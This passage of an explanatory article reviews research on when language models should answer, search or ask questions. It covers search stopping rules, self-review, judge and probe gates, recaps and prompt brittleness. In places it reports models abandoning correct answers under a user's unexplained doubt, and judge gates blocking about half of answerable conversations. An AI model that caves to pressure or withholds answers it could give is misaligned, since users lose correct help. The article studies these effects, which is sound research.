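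To test whether the agents were now stopping because of the evidence, the researchers compared decisions made at the same step. They took the probability of answering when every result so far had been rated useless, and subtracted the probability when the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. The difference should be positive for an agent that stops because useless results are piling up. When the agents could see the running count, it was between −0.14 and −0.24 for the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, answered many more questions correctly with the count, but only because it stopped earlier regardless of what it had found.

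### A stopping rule in code

A counter in the harness, the software that runs the agent, reliably made the agents stop based on their ratings. After five ratings of useless in a row, the harness removed the search tools, so the agent could only answer. A rating of useful reset the counter.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, without and with this rule. The last column averages over all six patterns of tool failure, including the one with no failure.

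| Agent | Tool always fails | Average of six patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 → 38.0 | 50.1 → 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.0 → 51.0 | 63.2 → 65.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7 → 26.7 | 50.9 → 57.2 |

Claude Sonnet 5 needed the rule least. Without it, Sonnet was the only model whose decision to stop depended partly on the evidence, and it answered 69 of 100 questions when the tool was broken. Its average gain of about 2 points from the rule is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 questions per pattern. However, on the questions where the rule took effect, Sonnet without the rule had used its whole budget 45% of the time.

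On accuracy alone, some prompts beat the rule. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 19.2% unaided, 23.7% with the rule, 32.8% with a prompt that stated the action limit, and 36.0% with the running count. On the first 200 questions, Haiku averaged 51.8% unaided, 56.1% with the stopping rule in its prompt, and 61.1% with the rule in code. It did best, at 66.3%, with a prompt that stated the action limit and deducted 0.05 points per search. It reached that score by answering almost every question, largely regardless of whether its searches had been useful. Part of the lead may come from a repair to the output format that was applied only in the prompt conditions, but an operator who cares only about accuracy would have good reason to try the search penalty first. The study did not combine the penalty with the coded rule for Haiku.

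The coded rule had costs of its own:

- **Extra calls.** Asking for a rating after every result added three to five model calls per question. If each of those cost as much as a search, the rule would be worse value than no fix at all for each of the four open models. Reading the rating out of the agent's own reasoning with a simple keyword program avoided most of this and kept accuracy within about a point for three models. It failed for Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom wrote a rating down.
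- **Giving up too soon.** When the search tool recovered after exactly five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41.0% to 19.7%, and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. The threshold of five suited tools that recovered within three failures, and a different tool would need a different threshold.
- **Wrong answers in place of no answer.** With the tools withdrawn, Haiku was right on 114 of the 284 questions where it had rated five results useless, which leaves 170 that it did not get right. The benchmark gives zero for a wrong answer and zero for none, but users may well prefer to hear that the search failed. A product could make that the forced exit instead.

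The agent's self-report was not always the best signal, either. The researchers replaced it with a crude program that marked a result as useless if it contained fewer than a quarter of the question's main words. The program did about as well as the agent's own ratings on the original questions, but around 3 points worse on a fact-checking task.

### Reviewing a finished answer

An operator can instead let the model answer and then ask it to check its work. Researchers have studied this form of self-check the longest, and the early results were poor.

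Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise their answer, and answer again using the criticism. The table shows accuracy on school maths problems and multiple-choice commonsense questions before review and after one and two rounds.

| Model | Maths | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 |
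| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 |

No model improved. GPT-4-Turbo's drops could be due to chance, since it answered only 200 questions of each kind, but GPT-3.5 lost almost half its accuracy on the commonsense questions. Several of the wrong options on those questions look plausible, and asking the model to find problems seems to have led it to choose one of them.

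Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to experiments that used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so that only wrong answers went back for review. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose to 84.3%. The model could often produce a better answer once its first had been marked wrong, but it could not identify wrong answers by itself.

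They also asked whether the extra computation would improve accuracy more if used differently. One round of review takes three model calls. When a slightly older version of GPT-3.5 instead used three calls to answer each maths problem independently and took the majority answer, its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 82.5%.

A simple challenge from the user can do similar damage. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models answered classification questions and a simulated user then questioned the answer without giving a reason. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answer 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. The drop depended heavily on the wording. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

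The models were not flipping at random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones, so its doubts carried some information. It lost 6.4 points anyway, because it had many more right answers to spoil. If a is the accuracy before the review, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and b the share of right answers that it breaks, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × b

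A review only helps if r/b, the rate at which the model repairs wrong answers divided by the rate at which it breaks right ones, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its starting accuracy. This threshold rises with accuracy, so a model that is usually right has to be very good at spotting its own errors. GPT-4 started at 88.4%, so it needed a ratio above 7.6, but its ratio was below 3.

### Where a review helps now

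Newer models do better, particularly when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review their answers to logic problems, difficult exam questions and word games. Taken together, the models improved their accuracy or game scores on every benchmark.

The largest gains by far came on satisfiability problems, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and its review did not change any correct answer to a wrong one. Averaged over the five models, the review removed about two thirds of the errors.

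Haiku's review was unreliable on tasks without an easy check. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected 12.75% of all answers and made 13.25% wrong, for a net loss of half a percentage point. On expert-level exam questions, Haiku's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after review, even though the review overturned about three quarters of the answers it had originally got right. In the word game Codenames, where players give one-word clues and no clue is simply correct, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. None of the other four models got worse at that game.

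Stav and colleagues also compared the types of question within one of the reasoning benchmarks. Two language models scored each type for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it requires. Gains from review tended to be larger for types with higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning. When both scores were low, as for recommending a film, the gain was usually negligible or negative.

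These findings are compatible with the 2023 results, since GPT-3.5 had no easy way to check a commonsense answer. Better models probably also explain some of the change. An old objection still applies, because Stav and colleagues compared the reviewed answer with a single first attempt. A majority vote over the same number of calls might have done as well.

### Models that already check too much

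Many current models reason at length before they reply and check themselves without being prompted. To see how much of this checking is useful, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, split four models' reasoning on competition maths into steps and had GPT-5 label each one. In many cases, about a third or more of the steps were reflections on the model's own work. For Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58% of those reflections rechecked a result the model already had, and about 85 to 95% of these rechecks confirmed it.

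More checking was not a sign of a harder problem. All four models reflected most on MATH500, the easiest of the hard benchmarks, and Qwen3-8B's reflections on easier problems contained a larger share of rechecks.

The researchers did not remove every recheck, because even one that catches an error once in ten tries may be worth doing. They built a store of past rechecks, labelled by whether each had found a mistake. When the model began a new recheck, a program looked up similar ones, and if those had rarely found a mistake, it inserted a short instruction to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with no loss of accuracy.

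An operator who adds "check your work carefully" to the prompt of such a model may therefore get more of the checking that the model already does too often. It is better to ask for one specific check that the model tends to skip, such as whether the user has given a purchase date. We cannot tell from the maths traces whether these models also overcheck for missing facts. The models that Gu and colleagues studied failed to detect about half of the missing premises, which suggests that rechecking sums and checking the question are separate behaviours.

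### When a self-report is worth having

How reliable a model's report is depends first on what the model has to compare. The models judged well when they could check a search result against the question or test a proposed solution to a logic formula line by line. "Do I have all the information I need?" is harder to answer, because the answer may depend on something the user has not mentioned. As with the deferral rule, naming the needed facts in advance makes it easier.

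The model's report then has to be tested on conversations where someone knows at which turn the last necessary fact arrived. YES before that fact has arrived and NO once it has should be counted as separate errors, because overall accuracy is misleading. In a conversation with four incomplete turns and one complete one, a model that always writes NO is right 80% of the time but never answers the user.

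Finally, something outside the model has to act on the report. In the Stanford experiment, the scoring software ignored the answer when the flag was NO, but the premature text could stay in the conversation and nothing could overrule a mistaken NO. A product can respond to a NO by showing the user only the request for the missing facts and keeping any early calculation out of the context. After a set number of NO flags, or once the user indicates they have nothing to add, it can require the model either to answer and state its assumptions or to admit that the question can't be answered. Nobody has yet tested these measures together on sharded conversations, and the useless-search study suggests that the number of flags would need tuning for each product.

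The model's self-report is sometimes unnecessary. If customers enter the facts for a refund in separate boxes, a few lines of code can check for empty boxes. The model's judgment is more useful when a customer has typed everything into one rambling message. In that case, the operator can ask the model to copy out each fact it found instead of asking whether it is ready.

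## Letting a separate judge or program decide when to answer

With a readiness flag, one model call both decides whether the facts are complete and writes the reply. A judge gate moves that decision to a separate call. This keeps a model that tends to answer too soon from doing so, provided the judge is right.

### Two judges and their results

Chen and colleagues ran this procedure at each turn of the sharded maths problems:

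1. The judge reads the conversation so far. A short prompt asks whether it contains enough information to attempt a final answer, and the judge returns YES or NO.
2. After NO, the assistant makes no answer attempt and the user goes on to the next fact.
3. After YES, the assistant replies under the benchmark's ordinary system prompt, which says nothing about waiting.
4. If the judge still returns NO when the user has no facts left, the conversation scores zero.

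In one version, GPT-4o-mini judged for all five models. In the other, each model judged its own conversations in a second pass with a judge's system prompt. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-13B | Phi-4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 39.2 | 44.7 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 28.5 | 36.8 | 45.6 | 37.9 | 42.5 | 38.3 |
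| Change | −10.7 | −7.9 | −13.3 | −16.5 | −18.7 | −13.4 |
| Model judges itself | 30.7 | 4.4 | 37.7 | 30.0 | 63.0 | 33.2 |
| Change | −8.5 | −40.3 | −21.2 | −24.4 | +1.8 | −18.5 |

The gates lowered scores far more than the two prompt fixes, which lowered them by about 3 points on average. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge made all five models worse, including OLMo and Phi-4, which had gained from both prompts. The only improvement in the table is Phi-4's 1.8 points when it judged itself, which is well within the margin of error.

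Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 45 of its 1,030 conversations when it acted as its own judge, probably because its judging pass almost never returned YES. A formatting fault, such as the software failing to read a verdict wrapped in a sentence, would produce the same score, and the paper does not identify the cause.

### How often a gate can afford to stay shut

A short calculation shows how accurate a judge has to be at the end of a conversation. Let C be the single-turn ceiling, B the accuracy without a gate, and f the share of conversations in which the judge still returns NO after the last fact. Those conversations score zero. If the model reaches its ceiling in all the others, then

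accuracy with the gate ≤ (1 − f) × C

and the gate can only help if f < 1 − B/C.

Phi-4 scores 61.2 without a gate and has a ceiling of 89.4, so to improve on that score its gate must wrongly stay shut in fewer than about 31% of conversations (1 − 61.2/89.4 = 0.315). For Llama-3.1-8B, with 44.7 against 71.5, the limit is about 37%. Replacing B in the same formula with a gate's actual score gives the value of f that would by itself explain that score. The table shows the limit and this value of f as percentages.

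| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-13B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest f at which a gate could help | 34.9 | 37.5 | 30.7 | 33.8 | 31.5 |
| f that would explain the GPT-4o-mini result | 52.7 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 53.9 | 52.5 |
| f that would explain the self-judging result | 49.0 | 93.8 | 55.6 | 63.5 | 29.5 |

With GPT-4o-mini as judge (the middle row), all five models scored about half of their ceiling, even though those ceilings range from 60 to 89. A judge that blocked about half of all conversations, regardless of the model, would produce this pattern.

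Chen and colleagues do not report f for either gate, so over-blocking is the likely cause but has not been measured. The main alternative, a judge that returned YES too early, is a weaker explanation because it would mostly let the conversation run as it does without a gate, and so probably wouldn't push the score far below the ungated one. Blocking explains the low score more easily, whether it happened at the end or at an earlier turn where a guess would have been right.

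The formula is only approximate. If the gate stays shut mainly on the hardest problems, the remaining ones are easier than average, and accuracy can rise somewhat above the limit. But the model still receives its facts over several messages, so it may not reach its single-turn ceiling even when the gate opens at the right moment. In that case, the real limit on f is lower than the table suggests.

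An operator can estimate f before building anything else by running the judge alone on finished conversations and counting how often it returns NO. With 100 conversations and a true rate of 30%, the estimate is accurate to within about 9 percentage points, which would be enough to reject a judge that blocks half the conversations.

The judge's question is no easier for a second model to answer. The fourth message of the snowball problem would mislead a careful judge as easily as a model checking itself. After the fifth message, an overcautious judge could return NO because nobody has said whether Jay already has some snowballs.

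### A gate that reads the model's internal activity

A judge could do better with more information than the transcript contains. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built a gate from a probe, which is a simple statistical classifier. The probe estimates the probability that information is missing, using the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. This requires access to the model's internals, which operators of closed models do not have.

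The researchers wrote 423 conversations in which the user reveals one requirement per message. The tasks are to solve school maths problems, write small Python functions, and write sentences that describe a data record. A fixed rule marks each turn as answerable or not. In about a fifth of the conversations, the user has given all the necessary facts before the last message, so a gate cannot succeed just by counting turns.

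When the probe's estimate reaches 0.5, the gate blocks the answer and adds a prompt that makes the model ask one question about the most important missing fact. A simulated user then answers from the facts not yet revealed.

In one conversation, the user wants to know how much Maria raises if she bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each. After the user mentioned the 6 trays, the probe's estimate was 0.995, and Qwen3.5-9B asked how many muffins each tray held. After the user replied, the estimate was 0.793, and the model asked for the price. After the user gave the price, the estimate fell to 0.345, although the user had not yet mentioned the donation, and the model answered too early with $144. The user mentioned the donation in the next message, and the model corrected its answer to $108.

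The study compares the probe with three other gates that use the same prompt to ask questions. An oracle gate uses the true labels to trigger a question exactly when a necessary fact is missing. A position gate triggers questions until the user has revealed everything in the script, necessary or not. A random gate triggers questions as often as the probe does, but at random. The table gives the percentage of conversations that succeeded. It also includes a prompt that told the model to ask when unsure, and a recap that restated all the user's messages before the final answer.

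| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 75.9 | 81.1 | 45.9 | 76.6 |
| Random gate | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Probe gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Oracle gate | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Position gate | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |
| Final recap | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

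The probe worked well as a detector. Between 74% and 88% of the questions it triggered came on turns that lacked a necessary fact, compared with 54% to 58% for the random gate. Without a gate, 92% to 99% of conversations contained a premature answer. The probe cut that to between 23% and 69%, depending on the model.

The probe gate's effect on final success was much less impressive. It significantly raised success for Granite and Gemma, significantly lowered it for Qwen, and made no clear difference for Ministral. For Granite, the prompt to ask when unsure beat the probe gate by 13 points, but the same prompt slightly lowered the other three models' scores. In a separate test on single questions, a one-line instruction to abstain beat the probe gate on all four models, by 5 to 9 points.

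Kamiński and colleagues also report something close to f. At the final turn, when all the necessary facts were available, the probe would still have triggered a question in 19.1% of Qwen's conversations and 7.8% of Granite's. Both figures are well below the limits of 31 to 37% calculated for the Stanford models. The benchmarks differ, and an unnecessary question here does not automatically score zero. Still, Qwen's result suggests that a gate can wrongly block answers less often than the calculated limit and still lower success.

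Reading the model's internals may not be necessary. A classifier that looked only at which words the user had written separated complete from incomplete turns almost as well as the probe did. Given one random turn of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly 91% of the time, against about 93% for the probe. Nobody built a gate from this classifier, but an operator of a closed model could. The classifier would need to be trained on labelled conversations from the product itself. Probes trained on single questions transferred badly to conversations, judging the facts sufficient one or two turns too early in 74 to 98% of them.

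### What the oracle gate shows

The oracle gate makes no detection errors, so its lead over the probe gate is the most a better detector could add. That lead is zero for Granite, 1 point for Ministral, 3 for Qwen and 8 for Gemma. For Qwen, even the oracle gate scored 4 points lower than no gate, so a better detector would not make this gate worthwhile for that model.

Part of the reason is that premature answers did little harm in this test. Under the probe gate, conversations with a premature answer succeeded about as often as those without one, to within 4 points, because the models revised their answers when new facts arrived, as in the muffin example. The researchers attribute most of the remaining difficulty to how the models use the clarifications they receive. Asking at the wrong moments also did harm, as the random gate lowered the scores of three of the four models by more than 20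 points.

The position gate, however, beat the oracle gate on all four models, by 4 to 10 points, so the oracle is not an upper limit for every possible gate. The two behave differently only when the user has given all the necessary facts but still has optional details to add. At that point, the oracle gate lets the model answer, while the position gate makes it keep asking. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that more persistent asking can help. A product cannot copy the position gate directly, because the gate requires knowing how much the user has left to say.

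Chen and colleagues did not run an oracle gate on the Stanford maths problems, though it would also have been informative. It would never open early or stay shut at the end, so any remaining distance from the ceiling would have to come from something other than bad timing, such as difficulty combining facts from several messages.

### A minimum number of questions

Some gates need no judgment. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that rejects any answer until the model has asked a minimum number of questions. The coded stopping rule for searches also enforces a count, but it sets a maximum.

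The test used logic problems about a person named Alice. The model was given a set of rules, such as that anyone plain and proud is also smart, and had to decide whether Alice had a certain trait. It could ask about one other trait per turn. In the problems chosen for this experiment, three missing facts together determined the answer, and the program rejected any answer given before the third question. The model could still choose which traits to ask about, and could stop at any point after the third question.

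The main measure was whether the model had gathered enough facts to determine the answer. Accuracy would be misleading, because a guess between two options is right half the time. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gathered enough facts in 40.5% of the three-fact problems but answered 67.5% correctly. The table shows results without and with the minimum, across 400 conversations per model.

| | Enough facts gathered (%) | Turns per conversation |
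|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56.0 → 65.7 | 4.7 → 5.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 27.5 → 53.2 | 3.7 → 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B, high reasoning effort | 81.8 → 82.5 | 6.5 → 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 → 88.7 | 5.5 → 5.6 |

Both Qwen models improved significantly, while the changes for the other two could be due to chance. The rule helps models that stop too soon, but GPT-5-mini already asked more than five questions on average. The Qwen models also asked more questions than the rule required, possibly because a rejected answer hints that they still don't have enough facts and makes them more careful afterwards.

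Even with the rule, Qwen3-30B fell short in nearly half of its conversations, because asking three questions helps only if they cover the missing facts. When the researchers asked models to list the missing facts in advance, no model named the exact set in more than 20% of the three-fact problems, and telling them how many facts to pick helped only modestly. A minimum also doesn't stop a model from asking too many questions. GPT-5 gathered enough facts in 95.5% of the three-fact problems, but in 81.5% it kept asking after it had enough.

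The program also had the number of missing facts. Huang and colleagues point out that enforcing this number arguably gives the model information it would not normally have. They treat the gains as evidence of an ability that correction can bring out, not of what the models do unprompted. An operator who knows how many facts are needed usually also knows which ones, and checking for each of them is safer than counting questions.

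### Repeating what the user has said

Unlike these gates, which all control when the model answers, another kind of runtime fix changes what it reads. Laban and colleagues tested two simple versions on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using Python, database, API call and maths tasks. In SNOWBALL, each user message repeats all the earlier facts and adds a new one. In RECAP, the sharded conversation runs as usual, then one extra message restates everything and gives the model a last attempt.

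| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| With everything restated each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| With one final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

For GPT-4o, restating everything each turn recovered 18% of the loss (6.2 of 33.9 points), and the final recap recovered 52%. For GPT-4o-mini, they recovered 31% and 44%. The paper puts the gain from restating each turn at 15 to 20% of the loss, which fits GPT-4o but is too low for GPT-4o-mini.

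These gains are more consistent than those from the judge gates or the probe gate. In the experiment by Kamiński and colleagues, the final recap also scored 5 to 23 points higher than using no gate on all four models, and it was the best method for Qwen and Granite.

Even so, a recap fails to recover much of the lost accuracy. GPT-4o got 90.9% right when it received all the shards in a single message, but only 76.6% when a recap repeated them in one message at the end of a conversation. Much of the difference probably comes from its earlier attempts and assumptions, which were still in the context.

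Some of RECAP's 11-point lead over SNOWBALL for GPT-4o may come from an extra attempt and not from the timing of the restatement. The last user message contains the same facts in both versions, but RECAP adds a turn, which gives the model another attempt, and the benchmark keeps the best result.

Laban and colleagues call the final recap unrealistic, because there is no way to know during a conversation which of the user's messages will be the last. A gate might be more useful here than it has been so far if its YES triggered a recap instead of only permitting an answer. A mistaken YES would then do less damage, since the product could send another recap when more facts arrived. Kamiński's team tested gates and recaps separately but not together.

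### Rewriting the conversation

If the model's own earlier replies are part of the problem, repeating the user's words while keeping those replies is only a partial solution. Several methods from 2026 change the transcript more thoroughly, all without changing the model's weights.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* takes the view that the assistant misreads what the user means, so it puts a second model, called a Mediator, between them. The Mediator rewrites the user's input to make implied requirements explicit, and the assistant works from the rewritten version. The paper reports substantial performance recovery across a range of models. However, the Mediator cannot supply a fact that nobody has mentioned yet.

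*MT-OSC* (2026) condenses the chat history in the background as the conversation grows. In ten-turn conversations it removed up to 72% of the tokens, while accuracy stayed the same or improved across several benchmarks. It also helped when conversations contained distracting material. But if a summary dropped the melting snowballs, the error would become permanent, so an operator should check that the summary keeps every fact from the user.

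*SeDT* (2026) builds a prompt that gives earlier turns different weights, because a plain transcript implicitly weights them all the same. On the sharded benchmark, this prompt scored higher than the ordinary conversation for all three models tested, and the results were less erratic. The largest gain in average score was 37.7%.

A more drastic option is to delete all of the assistant's earlier replies. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier work in which doing this sometimes made the conversation no worse. But the replies need to stay when a user refers back to them, as in "use the second version you suggested". The paper also cites evidence that models struggle to find their own errors but can often correct one when told where it is, which would favour repairing a single bad reply over deleting them all.

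In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which users revise or withdraw requests. Across eight models, fully correct solutions were significantly rarer than when the user stated the final request in a single message. Keeping an explicit record of what the user currently wanted helped somewhat. Giving the models the true final state, which is rewriting's counterpart to the oracle gate, helped more but did not restore single-turn performance, so even a perfect summary would not have been enough in this setting. The setting is harder than the snowball problem because some of the old information is wrong, not just incomplete.

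### Extra calls, delay and extra questions

A judge gate adds one model call per turn. The Stanford conversations lasted a little over five turns on average, so each needed about five extra calls. Each call reads the whole conversation so far but writes only one word. The assistant cannot start its reply until the verdict arrives, so the user waits longer for the first word. An operator can avoid some of this delay by starting both calls together and discarding the reply after a NO, but then pays for the discarded replies. Chen and colleagues cite delay as a drawback of runtime fixes in general but give no measurements for their gates.

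A probe takes much less compute to run, because it reads numbers the model already computes. The expense is in labelling conversations, training the probe and hosting an open model.

Restating everything each turn makes the transcript grow quickly, and the model rereads all of it for every reply. In a five-message conversation with one new fact per message, the model reads 15 facts in total (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5). If every message also repeats the earlier facts, the total is 35 (1 + 3 + 6 + 10 + 15). A single recap after the fifth message brings the total to 25. The extra reading matters little for short maths problems but might matter in a long support conversation. Condensing the history reduces the amount of text, and *MT-OSC* does this in the background so the user does not have to wait.

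For many products, the user's patience will be the tightest limit on how many questions the model can ask, and some customers will leave. The probe gate in the study by Kamiński and colleagues added between 0.5 and 1.1 user messages per conversation. In 62 to 77% of the gated conversations, the model asked at least one question that the remaining facts could not answer, and the simulated user replied that there were no further details. With a scripted user who could not answer any questions, the gate lowered Qwen's success rate from 75.9% to 59.6% and Granite's from 58.9% to 49.2%. Real customers' ability to answer will fall somewhere between that of the two simulated users.

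## Testing a prompt fix across wordings, models and tasks

Chen and colleagues tested one wording of each prompt fix, on one kind of task. They also describe runtime fixes as "brittle to prompt design". A prompt is brittle if changing its wording or format, but not its meaning, causes large changes in results. If the deferral rule is brittle, its poor results might be due more to its particular wording than to a weakness of rules in general. The two studies that Chen and colleagues cite for brittleness both tested models that are now old.

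### Formatting and worked examples in older models

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, keeping the task, the examples and their order the same. Each prompt contained an instruction, some solved examples and a new case to classify. A program varied the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, the researchers drew ten formats at random and measured the spread (the highest accuracy minus the lowest).

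The median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. Two formats picked at random would usually differ by less than the best and worst do.

A format that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. In 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, switching to another format reversed the result by at least as much.

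In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) studied ReAct, a popular way of prompting agents with worked examples in which written thoughts alternate with actions. The agents played a text game about household chores, such as finding a spray bottle and putting it on the toilet. In the first experiments, the two worked examples always showed the same type of chore as the test, and only their contents changed. The table shows the percentage of chores completed.

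| Change to the worked examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |

The stock phrase told the agent to take a deep breath and work step by step. Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. The GPT models' results fit that conclusion, but Claude Opus lost almost half its successes. The scores for GPT-4 and Claude Opus are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each score may come from only 30 games, which would give a margin of error of up to 18 points.

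Success fell sharply when the worked examples showed a different type of chore from the test. The published version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added an online shopping task and newer models, including GPT-4o, and reached the same conclusion. An operator who illustrates a deferral rule with sample conversations about refunds should therefore check that the rule also works for deliveries.

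Chen and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that a model's habits are hard to override with a prompt, but neither study tested that. The studies show that details of a prompt can change accuracy on a task. If anything, this weakens the case against deferral rules, because a differently worded rule might have worked.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring produces much of the reported brittleness. Some benchmarks compare the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, rather than checking its written answer. Sclar and colleagues measured accuracy this way in their main results. Other benchmarks search the reply for an exact string and miss correct answers that are worded differently.

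Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt, and had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. With probability scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper reports a range of 17 points with the judge, but that is impossible for 12 scores with such a small standard deviation, so the true figure may be 1.7. On competition maths, scores from a careful program that recognised equivalent expressions were about as stable as the judge's.

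The researchers' own human check shows that some sensitivity to the prompt is real. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 prompts. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of questions overall, ranging from 52% on the hardest science questions to 88% on short factual ones. On the other 27%, the model was right under some prompts and wrong under others. The averages stayed steady because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. An operator whose customers each ask one question may care about those changes even if the average doesn't move.

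A lenient judge can also miss failures. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises a test by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. The success rate was 65.7% when a judge model did the grading and 21.3% when a program checked each instruction. A judge suits questions where only the meaning matters, but an exact check is better for a readiness flag that other software has to read, because a flag in the wrong format would also fail in the product.

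### Newer models and long lists of rules

Format and wording still affect how current models behave, especially near the limits of what they can handle. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the same rules written as markdown, plain text, prose or a table. No format was best for every model. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one. In a separate test of recall from long documents, one model's accuracy varied by 48 points between formats at 128,000 tokens, although all the models did well with shorter documents.

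Kutomanov also describes a test by Dong and colleagues in which models had to pass every one of several close variants of a task to succeed at it. Even GPT-5, the most robust model, scored 18.3% lower than on the ordinary test. Part of such a drop can come from chance. If a model passes each of five variants 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it passes all five only 77% of the time.

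How well a model follows an instruction also depends on how many others it is given. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Some models were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined, some declined steadily, and others dropped quickly from the start. Models tended to miss words late in the list, most noticeably when it had 150 to 200 words.

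Those limits are out of date for this task. In May 2026 the software company Arize repeated the test and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that the older models behaved as before, while GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro started missing words on lists of around 750.

But including a word is an easy instruction. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, combined up to 12 constraints drawn from 36 kinds, such as avoiding a letter, writing exactly three paragraphs or limiting word length. A program checked every reply. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, but with seven constraints it met all seven in fewer than half of its replies. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, and 12 of the models did so at three or fewer.

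Small failure rates add up when every constraint has to hold. A model that meets each of seven constraints 90% of the time, with independent failures, meets all seven in 48% of replies (0.9⁷). Arize counted the share of words included, which hides this effect, because even at 99% per word a report would almost never include all 5,000.

Runtime fixes helped little. Planning before writing made no difference, and allowing self-correction or up to five attempts raised the limit by only one or two constraints. The order of the constraints hardly mattered.

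The Stanford deferral rule has four clauses, and an operator may add it to a prompt that already has 30. These studies did not test rules about waiting, but they give good reason to test the rule inside the full prompt and to check whether the model still follows the older instructions. The rule's position is also worth testing, because in one experiment that Kutomanov reviews, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average.

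### A prompt that stopped models hedging

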